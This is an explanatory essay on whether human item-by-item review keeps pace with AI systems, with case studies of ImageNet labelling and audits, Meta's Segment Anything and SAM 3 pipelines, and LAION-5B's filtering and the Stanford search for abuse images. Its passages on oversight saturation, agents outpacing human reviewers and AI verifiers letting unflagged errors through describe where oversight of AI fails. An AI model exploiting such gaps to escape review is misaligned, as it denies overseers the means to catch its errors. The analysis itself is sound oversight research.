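# When AI developers say there is too much for people to review item by item

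## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

Companies that build AI systems rely on human reviewers to label the images a model learns from, rate the answers it gives and approve commands before it runs them on a computer. Each thing a reviewer judges is an item. In per-item review, a person judges every item separately before anyone uses it or it takes effect.

Developers often argue that when there are N items to review, people cannot judge them all, so something else must. This argument comes up in labelling images, collecting training data from the web, rating model answers, moderating content, approving actions by agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps), reviewing AI-written code and studying models' internal workings.

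Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a recent version of the argument in *When AI builds itself*. The paper reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic reasons that if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review will become the bottleneck. Researchers who study the inside of models have a similar complaint about features, the internal patterns that stand for concepts. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists interpreting features among the tasks that are hard to scale.

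The middle step is the weak point, because whether people can judge N items depends on what counts as an item, how closely they have to look and what the judgment is for.

### Hours needed and hours available

The work that per-item review takes is a product of three numbers:

hours needed = items × judgments per item × time per judgment

Per-item review is feasible if the reviewer-hours it needs fit within the review budget, meaning the reviewer-hours available for that set of items. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) states much the same condition for patent offices, courts and scientific journals: the number of submissions times the reviewer time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available.

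Sometimes there are too many items for people to review each one, but a random sample can still answer some questions about them. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Reading each message once, at ten seconds a message, would take about 6.9 million hours for each day of traffic, which would require roughly 1.4 million full-time staff working 1,800 hours a year. At the same pace, one person could read a random sample of 10,000 messages in about 28 hours, and that sample would give a good estimate of what share ask for medical advice.

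All three factors are partly a matter of choice, starting with what counts as an item. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) want auditors to examine AI-written research code by the "contribution", a unit of work with one purpose, such as a change to a training recipe. A single contribution may hold hundreds of commits (saved changes to the code), so counting contributions instead of commits can shrink N a hundredfold. The auditor then sees what the work was for and whether it succeeded, but may never see a particular line of code.

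The number of judgments per item is also a choice. Using three readers and a majority vote takes three times as much work as using one reader, but it also shows where people disagree. Time per judgment is the easiest factor to cut, but cutting it makes the judgments worse. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

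An organisation can also keep every item formally under review without enough reviewer time to check them all properly. Suppose reviewers face 1,000 items, 1% of them bad, and catch 80% of the bad ones, so two get through. If the volume doubles and hurried reviewers catch only 60%, eight get through, four times as many, even though every item is still reviewed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before anyone notices a particular failure.

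The budget can grow, since organisations can hire. Naito's main result is that hiring delays overload by less than one might expect when the load compounds. If the load grows 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by 11.4 years. The result assumes that outsiders decide how much arrives, as they do at a patent office. Naito leaves out institutions that control their own caseload, and an AI developer running its own coding agents is much closer to one of those. Anthropic's engineers could merge less code. The review bottleneck the company describes therefore threatens its pace of development, which would be a real loss, but it doesn't make full review impossible.

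### Four claims that "scale" runs together

People who say that review does not scale may mean that it costs too much, takes too long, involves items that are too hard to judge, or involves items that nobody should read. Factories faced the problems of cost and time long ago. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives three reasons for inspecting only part of a batch: the test destroys the product, full inspection costs too much, or it takes too long. Reading a chat message does not destroy it, so the first reason doesn't really apply here.

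If the obstacle is cost, the developer can overcome it by spending more or by making each judgment cheaper. The useful comparison is between what the developer would have to spend and what the errors would cost otherwise. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that even where people could oversee an agent effectively, the cost may undercut the reason for having one.

Speed is a separate problem, because even a large staff may review the work too late. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who must follow an agent's intermediate steps while the agent produces them faster than anyone can meaningfully review. Extra reviewers would not help much if each step depends on the one before and the agent has to wait for an answer every time. A rule or automatic check that gives an immediate answer helps, as does a way for people to undo the action afterwards,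 though some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

Some items are too hard for a person to judge even with a week to spend on them. More time does little for a reviewer who cannot tell a correct proof from a subtly wrong one. The remedy has to make the reviewer more capable or break the item into parts that the reviewer can check. Bodkin and colleagues distinguish this problem from volume, and they expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. If they are right, much of what developers now describe as a limit of human ability is still a shortage of reviewers' time.

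Privacy and distress are different reasons, because people could do the review but someone has decided that they shouldn't. The HBS AI Institute, at Harvard Business School, describes a study of how people use ChatGPT in which the researchers sampled about 1.1 million messages without anyone on the team seeing what users had written. At ten seconds each, reading the whole sample would have taken about 3,000 hours, less than two years' work for one person. The researchers could have managed that, but they used automatic classifiers to protect the users, so a bigger budget would not have changed their decision. In content moderation, the concern is harm to the people who have to view the material, and Tarleton Gillespie's *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* questions whether platforms should automate that work even if they can.

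### What the review is for

Review also serves several purposes, and a method that is good for one may be useless for another. The developer may want to estimate how often something goes wrong, or to catch every bad item before it does harm. It may need human judgments as examples from which a model learns what people prefer. Or it may need a named person who knows what the system did and takes responsibility for it.

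A random sample serves the first purpose very well. If 1% of a billion items are bad and people judge 10,000 of them at random, they will find about 100 bad ones and can conclude that the true rate is between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. The precision depends almost entirely on the sample size, so the estimate would be about as good for a trillion items.

The same sample is almost useless for catching bad items. Reviewers have found 100 of the ten million in the set, and the other 9,999,900 go out. A random sample catches bad items only in proportion to how much of the set people read, so catching half of them means reading half of everything. Reviewers can do better if they have clues about where to look, but then they rely on the source of those clues.

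People don't have to judge every item to provide a training signal, but the items they judge need to be varied enough for a model to learn a pattern that holds for the rest. Developers have to find out by experiment how few items are enough.

Answerability is the hardest to reduce to a count. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), agents already act faster and in greater volume than the legally responsible person can supervise, even with one person to one agent, and the gap becomes acute when a few people answer for many agents. Signing off on everything would not close that gap if the signer understood none of it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose that auditors pick a contribution and have the team behind it explain the work without help from AI. If the team fails, any release that depends on the work stops until someone has fixed the problem. Sampling can work here because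 it only needs to reveal a habit of submitting work that the team can't explain. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. The proposed scheme's benefit also depends on teams preparing better because they know they might be audited.

### The substitutes

Sampling is the oldest substitute for reviewing every item. The US military used it for bullets in the Second World War, since testing every bullet would have left none to ship. Inspectors tested a random sample from each batch and accepted or rejected the whole batch based on the result. NIST stresses that the main aim was to decide whether to accept the batch, and that estimating its quality precisely was secondary. An AI developer can use an audit sample (a subset that people judge to learn about the whole) to measure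 a failure rate or to decide whether a dataset or a model is fit for release.

Delegation means that a paid crowd, a fixed rule, a classifier or another AI model judges the items instead of the original reviewer. Such a delegate can check every item rather than a sample, but it makes two kinds of mistakes. Its false-negative rate is the share of bad items it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of good items it wrongly blocks. Anthropic now has Claude read proposed code changes before they merge. Looking back, the company found that running such a check on every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users, and missed about two thirds. People can learn a delegate's error rates only by judging some of the items themselves or by waiting for things to break. Developers often combine delegation with sampling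 and with escalation, where a person sees only what the delegate flags or cannot settle. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), for instance, draws on a sample of 0.1% of eligible new users and a classifier that sorts their messages into 53 categories. Statisticians have also developed ways to combine a few human ratings with many AI ratings.

In AI-assisted review, a person still makes the judgment but gets help from a model, such as a summary or a list of suspected errors. This can cut the time per judgment, and it is the only substitute aimed directly at items that are too hard. Researchers use the name scalable oversight for methods that let people supervise work too large or too difficult for them to judge unaided. The danger is that the person defers to the model instead of judging the item. Mitchell and colleagues point to research showing that people agree with a system's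 decision more often when they see it before forming their own. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading lab using formal scalable oversight protocols in production.

The last substitute changes the item or the volume to give people less to judge. A developer can ask people to approve a plan once instead of each step in it, or can produce less. Institutions outside AI do this openly. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim beyond the fifteenth, and Naito reports that applicants filed fewer claims after it introduced such fees in 2008. But they kept the same breadth of protection, so some of the examiner's work may only have moved into longer or denser claims. Asking for one approval of fifty commands can likewise move work into a larger item instead of removing it.

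### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose reviewers judge n random items and find nothing wrong. The true failure rate need not be zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could still be. If a share p of all items is bad, the chance that one random item is good is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are good is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

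(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, and advised using it for n above 30.

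The rule also works backwards, from the rate a developer wants to rule out to the reading it must pay for.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed | Hours at one minute each | Person-years of 1,800 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 | under 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50,000 | 28 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 50 million | 28,000 |

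Twenty-eight person-years is a lot of reading, but a large company could pay for it. The reading would give only modest assurance, because at 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure rate of one in a million still means 2,500 failures every day. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers never miss a failure. If they miss half, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to two in a million.

Safety tests of AI models are usually far smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the example of AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts. By the rule of three, a perfect score there is still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 0.6%. Kaur's own measure is how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. With 520 prompts, it is solid evidence for a rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100, favouring the lower rate by about fourteen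 to one. But it favours 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by only 1.3 to one, so the test provides almost no evidence about harms that rare.

A developer can learn more from each item instead of reading more items. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even when the actual answer was harmless, and extrapolated from the riskiest queries to much larger numbers of queries. With 900 queries they forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that real users send the same kinds of query as the test does, and its forecasts vary with which queries are in the test set.

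## ImageNet and Segment Anything: labelling images by the million

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test programs that recognise objects. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started it after arriving at Princeton in 2007. Schwarz (2025) recounts in *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* that Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and hoped to collect about a thousand labelled images for each kind of object. WordNet arranges its categories in a hierarchy, with "German shepherd" under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the competition that Li's team ran on ImageNet, which did much to convince other researchers that neural networks worked.

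### The estimate of 19 years

The plan was to download candidate images from the web and have people throw out the wrong ones. In *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, a set of slides from 2010, Li worked out how long the checking would take:

40,000 categories × 10,000 images × 3 checks ÷ 2 images a second = 600 million seconds

One person working without rest would need about 19 years, or about 93 years at 1,800 hours a year. Li concluded that no graduate student would want to do the project.

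If anything, the estimate was too low. At two images a second, a person can do little more than glance at each one, and three checks is in the middle of the team's range of two to five. With five checks at one second each, the same plan would take 63 years without rest.

The team had to check the images because the search engines' results were often wrong. Li reports that across 1,180 categories of mammal, an average of only 26% of the candidate images were correct. The figure was 80% for the bottlenose dolphin and 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

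The team first tried having undergraduates label the images, according to Li and Deng's 2017 retrospective, *Where have we been?*. They then considered having a machine do part of the labelling. But they wanted a dataset that would improve on the best algorithms of the day, and objected that one made by machine could only match them. The third attempt used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay strangers to do small tasks. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010.

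Crowdsourcing left the total work in Li's calculation at about 167,000 hours, but divided the elapsed time by the number of people working at once, which she put at between a hundred and a thousand. With a thousand people, each would have 600,000 seconds of work, about a week of non-stop labour or a month of full-time work. The figure of 19 years was right for one person, but human review was possible with a bigger review budget, which Mechanical Turk supplied.

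The collection grew from nothing in July 2008 to 3 million images that December and 11 million by April 2010. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. If about a quarter of candidates passed in every category, as with the mammals, workers would have had to look at roughly 55 million images to find 14 million good ones. Li's estimate assumed 400 million, but the project had since shrunk.

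### From search result to label

For each category, the team sent its WordNet synonyms to several image search engines. The engines returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team created more queries by adding words from the parent category (searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and by translating the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Each image's proposed label was the category the team had searched for.

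Workers then saw a grid of candidate images for a single category, with its definition and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked on every image that contained the object, so for each image they answered yes or no to one proposed label. The instructions told them to accept an image even if something partly hid the object or the scene was cluttered, because the team wanted varied pictures.

Some workers didn't read or understand the definition, which mattered for words with unusual senses. One of the WordNet categories called "keyboard", for example, is a holder with hooks for hanging up keys. Li's team added a short quiz on the definition and gave workers a way to report categories that nobody could picture.

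Careful workers still make mistakes, and they disagree more about some categories than others. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the ImageNet team therefore set the number of votes separately for each category. At least ten workers voted on each image in an initial random sample from the category. The team used those votes to build a table showing, for each pattern of yes and no answers, the probability that an image was a good example of the category. Each remaining image then went to one worker after another until that probability passed a fixed threshold. An image of a cat might need only a couple of votes, while one of a Burmese cat might need five.

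This was a sensible way to use reviewers' time, because the extra votes went to the categories where people disagreed. But the table measured agreement among workers, so if most of them made the same mistake, more votes would make the wrong answer look more certain.

### What the team still called infeasible

The challenge paper is about a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images, which the team used for its yearly competition. The competition was modelled on an earlier one, PASCAL VOC, which had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. Russakovsky and colleagues wrote that at the new size it was "no longer feasible" for a small group to label everything, which was true, and the team solved that problem by crowdsourcing the labels. They also called it infeasible to mark the location of every object in more than a million images.

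Workers drew boxes around every example of the labelled object in all 150,000 validation and test images (the images kept back for measuring performance) and in about 40% of the training images. One worker drew a single box, a second checked that it fitted, and a third checked whether any example still lacked a box. Drawing a box takes much longer than answering a multiple-choice question, so it was cheaper to have others check one drawing than to have several people draw the same box and compare the results. In a test on 200 images from each of ten categories, 97.9% of the images had a box around every example.

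A second competition task required programs to find every object from 200 categories in a picture. To penalise false detections, the organisers had to know which of the 200 were absent as well as which were present. With about 400,000 images, that came to 80 million yes-or-no questions. The team cut the number by asking broad questions first. If a worker said there was no animal in the picture, nobody had to ask about cats, dogs or horses. People still looked at every image and skipped only the questions that an earlier answer had settled.

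"Infeasible" in the challenge paper therefore meant something like "beyond our budget". The paper mentions COCO, a new dataset in which people had outlined 2.5 million separate objects by hand in 328,000 images. Outlining an object takes longer than drawing a box around it, but the COCO team had chosen to label fewer images in more detail.

### Five errors in 1,500 images

The ImageNet team checked the accuracy of its labels by auditing samples. They picked 80 categories at random at each level of the mammal and vehicle hierarchies and had an independent group check the images. On average, 99.7% of the labels were correct. For the competition subset, the researchers checked 1,500 test images themselves and found five errors, again an accuracy of 99.7%.

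The sampling is largely sound. The rule of three applies only to samples with no errors, but a similar calculation for five errors in 1,500 puts the true error rate below about 0.8%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate had been 6%, the researchers should have found about 90 errors.

Yet in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) reported label errors in 6% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They used the validation set because the test labels are secret. The ImageNet team had gathered the validation and test images together and split them at random, so the labels in both sets should be about equally good.

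Northcutt and colleagues used a trained model to choose which of the 50,000 images people would check. From its predictions, they estimated how often images of one category carried the label of another, which gave them an expected number of errors. They then flagged that many images, starting with those where the model's predictions most strongly favoured a different label. This left 5,440 images, about 11% of the set. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each image, alongside clear examples of both categories, and said whether it matched the original label, the model's predicted label, both or neither. The researchers counted the original label as an error unless at least three of the five workers chose it.

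They counted 2,916 errors. In 1,428 of these, most workers preferred the model's suggestion, in 597 most said that both labels applied, and in 293 most said that neither did. The remaining 598 had no majority. The other 2,524 flags, nearly half of the total, were false alarms.

The true number of errors may be higher, because nobody looked at the other 44,560 images. The model was trained on ImageNet's own training images, so where a whole category has the same mistake in both sets, the model may well have learned the mistake and not flagged it.

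For *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues took ten random validation images from each of the 1,000 categories and tried to establish what was in them. They considered it infeasible to ask untrained workers to choose from 1,000 labels, so they used models to narrow the choice. They combined the top five guesses from each of ten models with the original label, which gave about 14 different labels per image. Workers first judged each label separately, answering yes or no as in the original labelling. New workers then saw the labels accepted most often, usually fewer than five per image, side by side and picked one for each object and one for the main object.

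Of the 10,000 images, 2,156 contained objects from at least two categories. In 650 of those, most workers thought the main object was not the one the ImageNet label named.

The more damaging result is that a good part of the confusion came from the yes-or-no question itself. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one, even where they saw only one object. They settled on far fewer labels when they could compare them side by side. The original workers might well have done better with a different question.

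*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* by Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) combined the earlier corrections and found that the correctors disagreed with one another. About 57% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one study, and the studies gave identical labels for only 33% of the whole set. The remaining two thirds include images that at most one study had reviewed, so not all of those labels are in dispute. Where the studies agreed, the original label was right nearly 94% of the time.

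Kisel and colleagues then had an expert relabel four categories of similar animals. The expert judged 68% of the "mink" labels correct, 44% of "weasel" and 32% of "polecat". For "black-footed ferret", an endangered North American species, the expert judged only one validation image (2%) correctly labelled. Most of the other images in that category showed pet ferrets.

Their search for duplicates gives perhaps the clearest evidence of what went wrong. They found 797 validation images with a pixel-for-pixel copy in the training set, and in every case the two copies had different labels. The same photograph had come up in searches for two categories, and the workers for each category had accepted it.

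### Why the audit missed them

The auditors checked whether each label was correct for its image, which is nearly the same question the workers had answered. When ImageNet labels a photograph of a desk with a computer mouse, a keyboard and a monitor "mouse", both the worker and the auditor accept the label because the photograph shows a mouse. Neither has to say whether "desk" or "monitor" would fit as well. Both would also accept "black-footed ferret" as the label for a pet ferret if the auditor knew no more about ferrets than the worker did.

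Checking more images in the same way, even 150,000, would only have given the auditors a more precise estimate of how often people accept the proposed label. They needed to ask a different question or, for the ferrets, ask someone else.

The gap also depends partly on what counts as an error. "Mouse" isn't a false label for the photograph of the desk, and whether to call it an error depends on what the dataset is for. But this can't explain the whole gap, because most workers preferred another label for 1,428 images, or 2.9% of the validation set, which is nearly nine times the rate in the audit.

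Wrong or arbitrary labels may not matter very much for training, since a model can learn what a cat looks like from a category with some foxes in it. They matter more when researchers use them to measure progress. In the competition, the best programs' error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to about 3% at the end. That score allowed five guesses per image, which hides many of the cases where an image shows several objects. If a program gets only one guess, a wrong or arbitrary label counts against it even when its answer is sensible.

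Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet. But if the prevalence of mislabelled images rose by just 6%, a small model, ResNet-18, would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. The larger models had become better at reproducing the dataset's mistakes.

Tsipras and colleagues also found that workers accepted the best models' predictions almost as often as the official labels. Ordinary workers could therefore no longer tell whether a higher score meant better recognition or a closer fit to ImageNet's peculiarities. Hiring more of them would add hours of labour but would not solve this problem, because too few people knew the right answer when the distinctions were fine.

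### Segment Anything: from people to the model

Nine years after Russakovsky and colleagues called it infeasible to mark every object in a million images, Meta released a dataset with 1.1 billion masks in 11 million images. A mask marks exactly which pixels belong to an object. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers made the dataset. They needed the masks to train SAM, a model that takes a click or a box on an image and returns a mask of whatever is there.

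The web is full of captioned photographs but has hardly any segmentation masks, so the researchers used SAM to help make its own training data in three stages.

| Stage | Who made the outlines | Outlines | Images | Human time per outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted manual | People, with SAM's help | 4.3 million | 120,000 | 34 seconds, falling to 14 |
| Semi-automatic | SAM for the easier objects, people for the rest | 5.9 million | 180,000 | 34 seconds |
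| Fully automatic | SAM alone | 1.1 billion | 11 million | None |

In the first stage, professional annotators clicked on an object and SAM generated an outline, which they could correct with a brush and an eraser. They started with the most prominent objects and moved on to the next image once a mask took more than 30 seconds. The researchers retrained SAM six times on the new masks. As it improved, the annotators marked more objects per image, and their average time per mask fell to 14 seconds, six and a half times faster than the outlining for COCO.

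In the second stage, the researchers filled in the outlines that the software had produced with high confidence and asked the annotators to add what was missing. The number of outlines per image, including the automatic ones, rose from 44 to 72. The time per outline went back up to 34 seconds because people were now working on the objects that the model couldn't yet handle, so the increase didn't mean that the system had got worse.

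In the last stage, SAM drew all the outlines. The software placed a grid of 32 by 32 points over each image, and SAM generated possible outlines at each point. The software kept the outlines that SAM rated as accurate and that hardly changed when the cutoff for counting a pixel as part of the object moved slightly, then removed duplicates. The released dataset contains only these automatic masks.

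At 14 seconds each, people would have needed about 4.3 million hours, or some 2,400 person-years, to draw all 1.1 billion outlines. Meta could perhaps have paid for that, but it is hard to see why it would. Going by the times in the paper, the 10.2 million outlines from the first two stages took between 40 and 54 person-years, less than Li's estimate for ImageNet. The model learned from this human work and then produced about a hundred times as many outlines.

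The researchers left category labels off the Segment Anything masks (Meta, 2023). This helped a great deal, because assigning categories had caused so much trouble for ImageNet. People only had to find an animal's edges, which they could see without knowing any zoology, rather than decide whether it was a polecat or a ferret.

### Checking a billion outlines with 500 images

To check the automatic masks, the researchers picked 500 images at random, containing about 50,000 masks, and asked professional annotators to improve every mask using SAM and the editing tools. They then measured the overlap between the original and edited versions of each mask, meaning the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. The overlap was above 90% for 94% of the masks and above 75% for 97%.

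This design has an advantage over ImageNet's audit because annotators' corrections show how wrong a mask was, while a yes or no would record only whether they found it acceptable. "Segment Anything" cites earlier studies that put the overlap between two people's outlines of the same object at 85 to 91%, so by that standard the masks look about as good as human ones.

But this comparison favours the model, because two people who draw independently will differ along every edge, whereas an annotator who starts from a finished outline leaves most of it alone and may let small faults pass that they wouldn't have made themselves. The annotators also made their corrections partly with SAM, so where it tends to misplace an edge, the corrected version may have the same fault. The overlap figure also doesn't account for objects that SAM missed altogether, since they have no original mask to compare.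 If the sample is representative, about 33 million masks, or 3% of the total, would overlap with their corrected versions by 75% or less.

The researchers also had people rate SAM's outlines from 1 to 10 on several other datasets, and the average for each dataset fell between 7 and 9. In another test, a model trained on the automatic masks alone did nearly as well as one trained on all the masks, including those that people had drawn. This second test is probably more relevant for a training set, because it measures how well the masks work for training a model.

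### SAM 3: models that check the labels

Meta returned to the question of naming objects with SAM 3, which it published in November 2025. A user types a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", and the model has to outline every example in the picture. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a labelling system in which each item is now an image together with a phrase. The labelling can be wrong because an outline is poor or encloses the wrong thing, an example is missing, or the phrase doesn't apply to the picture at all.

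The system uses one model to suggest phrases for an image and another to draw outlines for each phrase. A first check accepts or rejects each outline, and a second determines whether the accepted outlines cover every example of the phrase. If they don't, a person adds, removes or redraws outlines until they do.

At first, people did both checks on 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. The researchers then used those verdicts to train versions of Llama 3.2, Meta's language model, to do the checking. People still corrected what failed and did some of the checking. The second phase added 122 million pairs, and a third, with more unusual subjects, added 19.5 million.

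Carion and colleagues measured the saving by having the same food and drink images labelled in four ways. Neither SAM 3 nor the AI verifiers had trained on this subject. A person working from only the phrase took 90 seconds per pair on average. Starting from SAM 3's outlines saved only four seconds. Splitting the job into the two checks and a correction, with people doing all three, saved the most time, a further 36 seconds, and brought the average down to 50. Handing the checks to the AI verifiers cut it to 23.

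The averages depend heavily on whether the phrase describes something in the picture. In 88.5% of pairs it doesn't, and human time for those fell from 71 seconds to 6, because a verifier can usually confirm that there is nothing to outline. Where the object was present, human time fell only from 236 seconds to 152. These pairs, about one in nine, take up about three quarters of the remaining human time.

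Carion and colleagues report that the AI verifiers are about as accurate as people. They took items that several people had judged, set one person's answer aside, and treated the majority answer among the others as correct. That person matched the majority on outline quality 75% of the time, and the AI verifier did so 77.7% of the time. In judging whether any examples were missing, the person matched the majority 81.8% of the time and the verifier 81.1%.

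These figures show that a verifier can do the job of one worker, but not that it is right, since the standard is what most workers think and the verifiers learned from workers' verdicts. A mistake that most people make would count as a correct answer, as it did in ImageNet's audit. The escalation also has a weakness, because people see a pair only if a check finds something missing. If the verifier wrongly decides that the outlines are complete, the pair goes into the dataset without anyone looking at it.

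The SAM 3 researchers dealt with several of ImageNet's problems. Annotators could reject a phrase as too vague, or say they were still unsure after looking it up, which the guidelines mention for animal species. The system also deliberately proposes similar but wrong phrases, such as "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua" for a picture of a Siamese cat, and keeps the ones that the current version of SAM 3 gets wrong. These give the model examples of distinctions that ImageNet's workers never had to make. Three experts labelled each image used to test the finished model, and the scoring allows for more than one valid reading of a phrase.

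The researchers also made a dataset without human labelling, with 1.7 billion pairs and 1.4 billion outlines in 39 million images. Even at 23 seconds each, people would have needed about 6,000 person-years to label these. Its quality is lower. On ordinary web images, a model trained with this data scored 42.5 on the paper's main measure, against 49.0 for one trained with the data that people had helped to correct. Carion and colleagues attributed the difference to the missing correction step, and they left the automatic dataset out of the later stages of training.

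Still, in the food and drink experiment, a model trained on automatic labels ended up better than the system that had produced them, which counts against the old objection that a machine-made dataset can only match the algorithm that made it. This happened only when the researchers mixed in high-quality data from other subjects, much of which people had checked or corrected. Without that data, the automatic labels did worse, and the gap between them and the human-corrected ones was wider. On new subjects, the verifiers could usually judge the quality of an outline straight away, but they needed a few thousand new human judgments to match people at spotting missing examples.

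For video, people still verify everything. Meta's set has 52,500 clips of up to half a minute each, and the researchers used automatic filters to pick clips with crowded scenes or objects that were hard to follow. In a test on such clips, people who started from SAM 3's outlines took about 54 minutes per phrase, compared with 38 for those who started from scratch, but they found 9% more objects.

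## LAION-5B: a training set that nobody read

Workers had looked at every picture in ImageNet. The image generators that appeared in 2022 needed hundreds of times as many pictures, with captions, and their developers mostly gave up on having people check them. That year LAION, a German non-profit, released the largest public collection, LAION-5B, which holds 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained it on parts of LAION-5B. LAION distributes only the links, so anyone training on the pictures must download them.

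### From 50 billion images to 5.85 billion

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for images with alt text, the description a page supplies for people who can't see the picture. Software detected the language of each description, downloaded the image, and threw out very small files and descriptions of fewer than five characters.

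The main filter was CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into vectors (lists of numbers) so that a picture and a fitting caption end up close together. The software scored how close each pair was and discarded English pairs below 0.28 and all others below 0.26, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion images. The team downloaded the images with roughly 300 small cloud machines, each of which processed 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion links take four to six months.

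People would have been far slower. At two images a second, the speed Li assumed for ImageNet, checking the finished set once would take:

5.85 billion images ÷ 2 images a second ≈ 2.9 billion seconds ≈ 812,500 hours ≈ 450 person-years

Checking every image in the finished set once would cost about $12 million at $15 an hour. A large company could have paid that, but it was well beyond the means of a small non-profit. Checking each image three times would take 1,350 person-years, and checking all 50 billion candidates once would take about 3,900.

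LAION itself has made the argument from scale. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the user mattmdjaga asked in *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?* whether LAION had filtered one of its datasets for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION's account replied that filtering every example was impossible "short of hiring people to review each image".

That was fair as far as cost goes, but hiring people would not have been a good solution either. Viewing such material is a crime in the United States, even for most researchers, and half a second is too short to judge someone's age. In cases like this, part of the obstacle is that most people shouldn't look at the items.

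People did make some of the decisions. For an earlier, smaller dataset, LAION set the CLIP cutoff at 0.3 after trying several values and having people judge how well the captions fitted the images. It later lowered the cutoff for English to 0.28. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) complain that the reason is unclear, and they suspect that LAION wanted to get past five billion image-caption pairs.

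Schuhmann and colleagues also used CLIP's vectors to filter out illegal images. They used other classifiers to score each image for nudity and for violent or degrading content, but tagged images that were flagged instead of removing them, so that users could decide whether to exclude them. The team tagged about 3% of the set as unsafe for work. They warned that harmful images were likely to get through, and advised against using the dataset for anything but academic research.

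### How the Stanford study searched

In December 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, the first systematic search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. He used two kinds of hash matching, a search for similar images, and machine-learning classifiers.

A hash is a short code computed from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anything in the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes from images that their analysts have already identified as child sexual abuse material. A computer can use the analysts' earlier judgments to check a new image against the list without anyone having to see it.

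Thiel explained the steps in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. His team started with the images that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe. They sent the links to PhotoDNA, a perceptual hashing service from Microsoft, which fetched the images and compared them with its list. The team passed any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff are allowed to look at such material, and the staff picked out the false alarms.

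Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA accepted about five queries a second by default. At that speed, checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years. Even the automatic check therefore couldn't cover everything, and the team had to choose which links to check.

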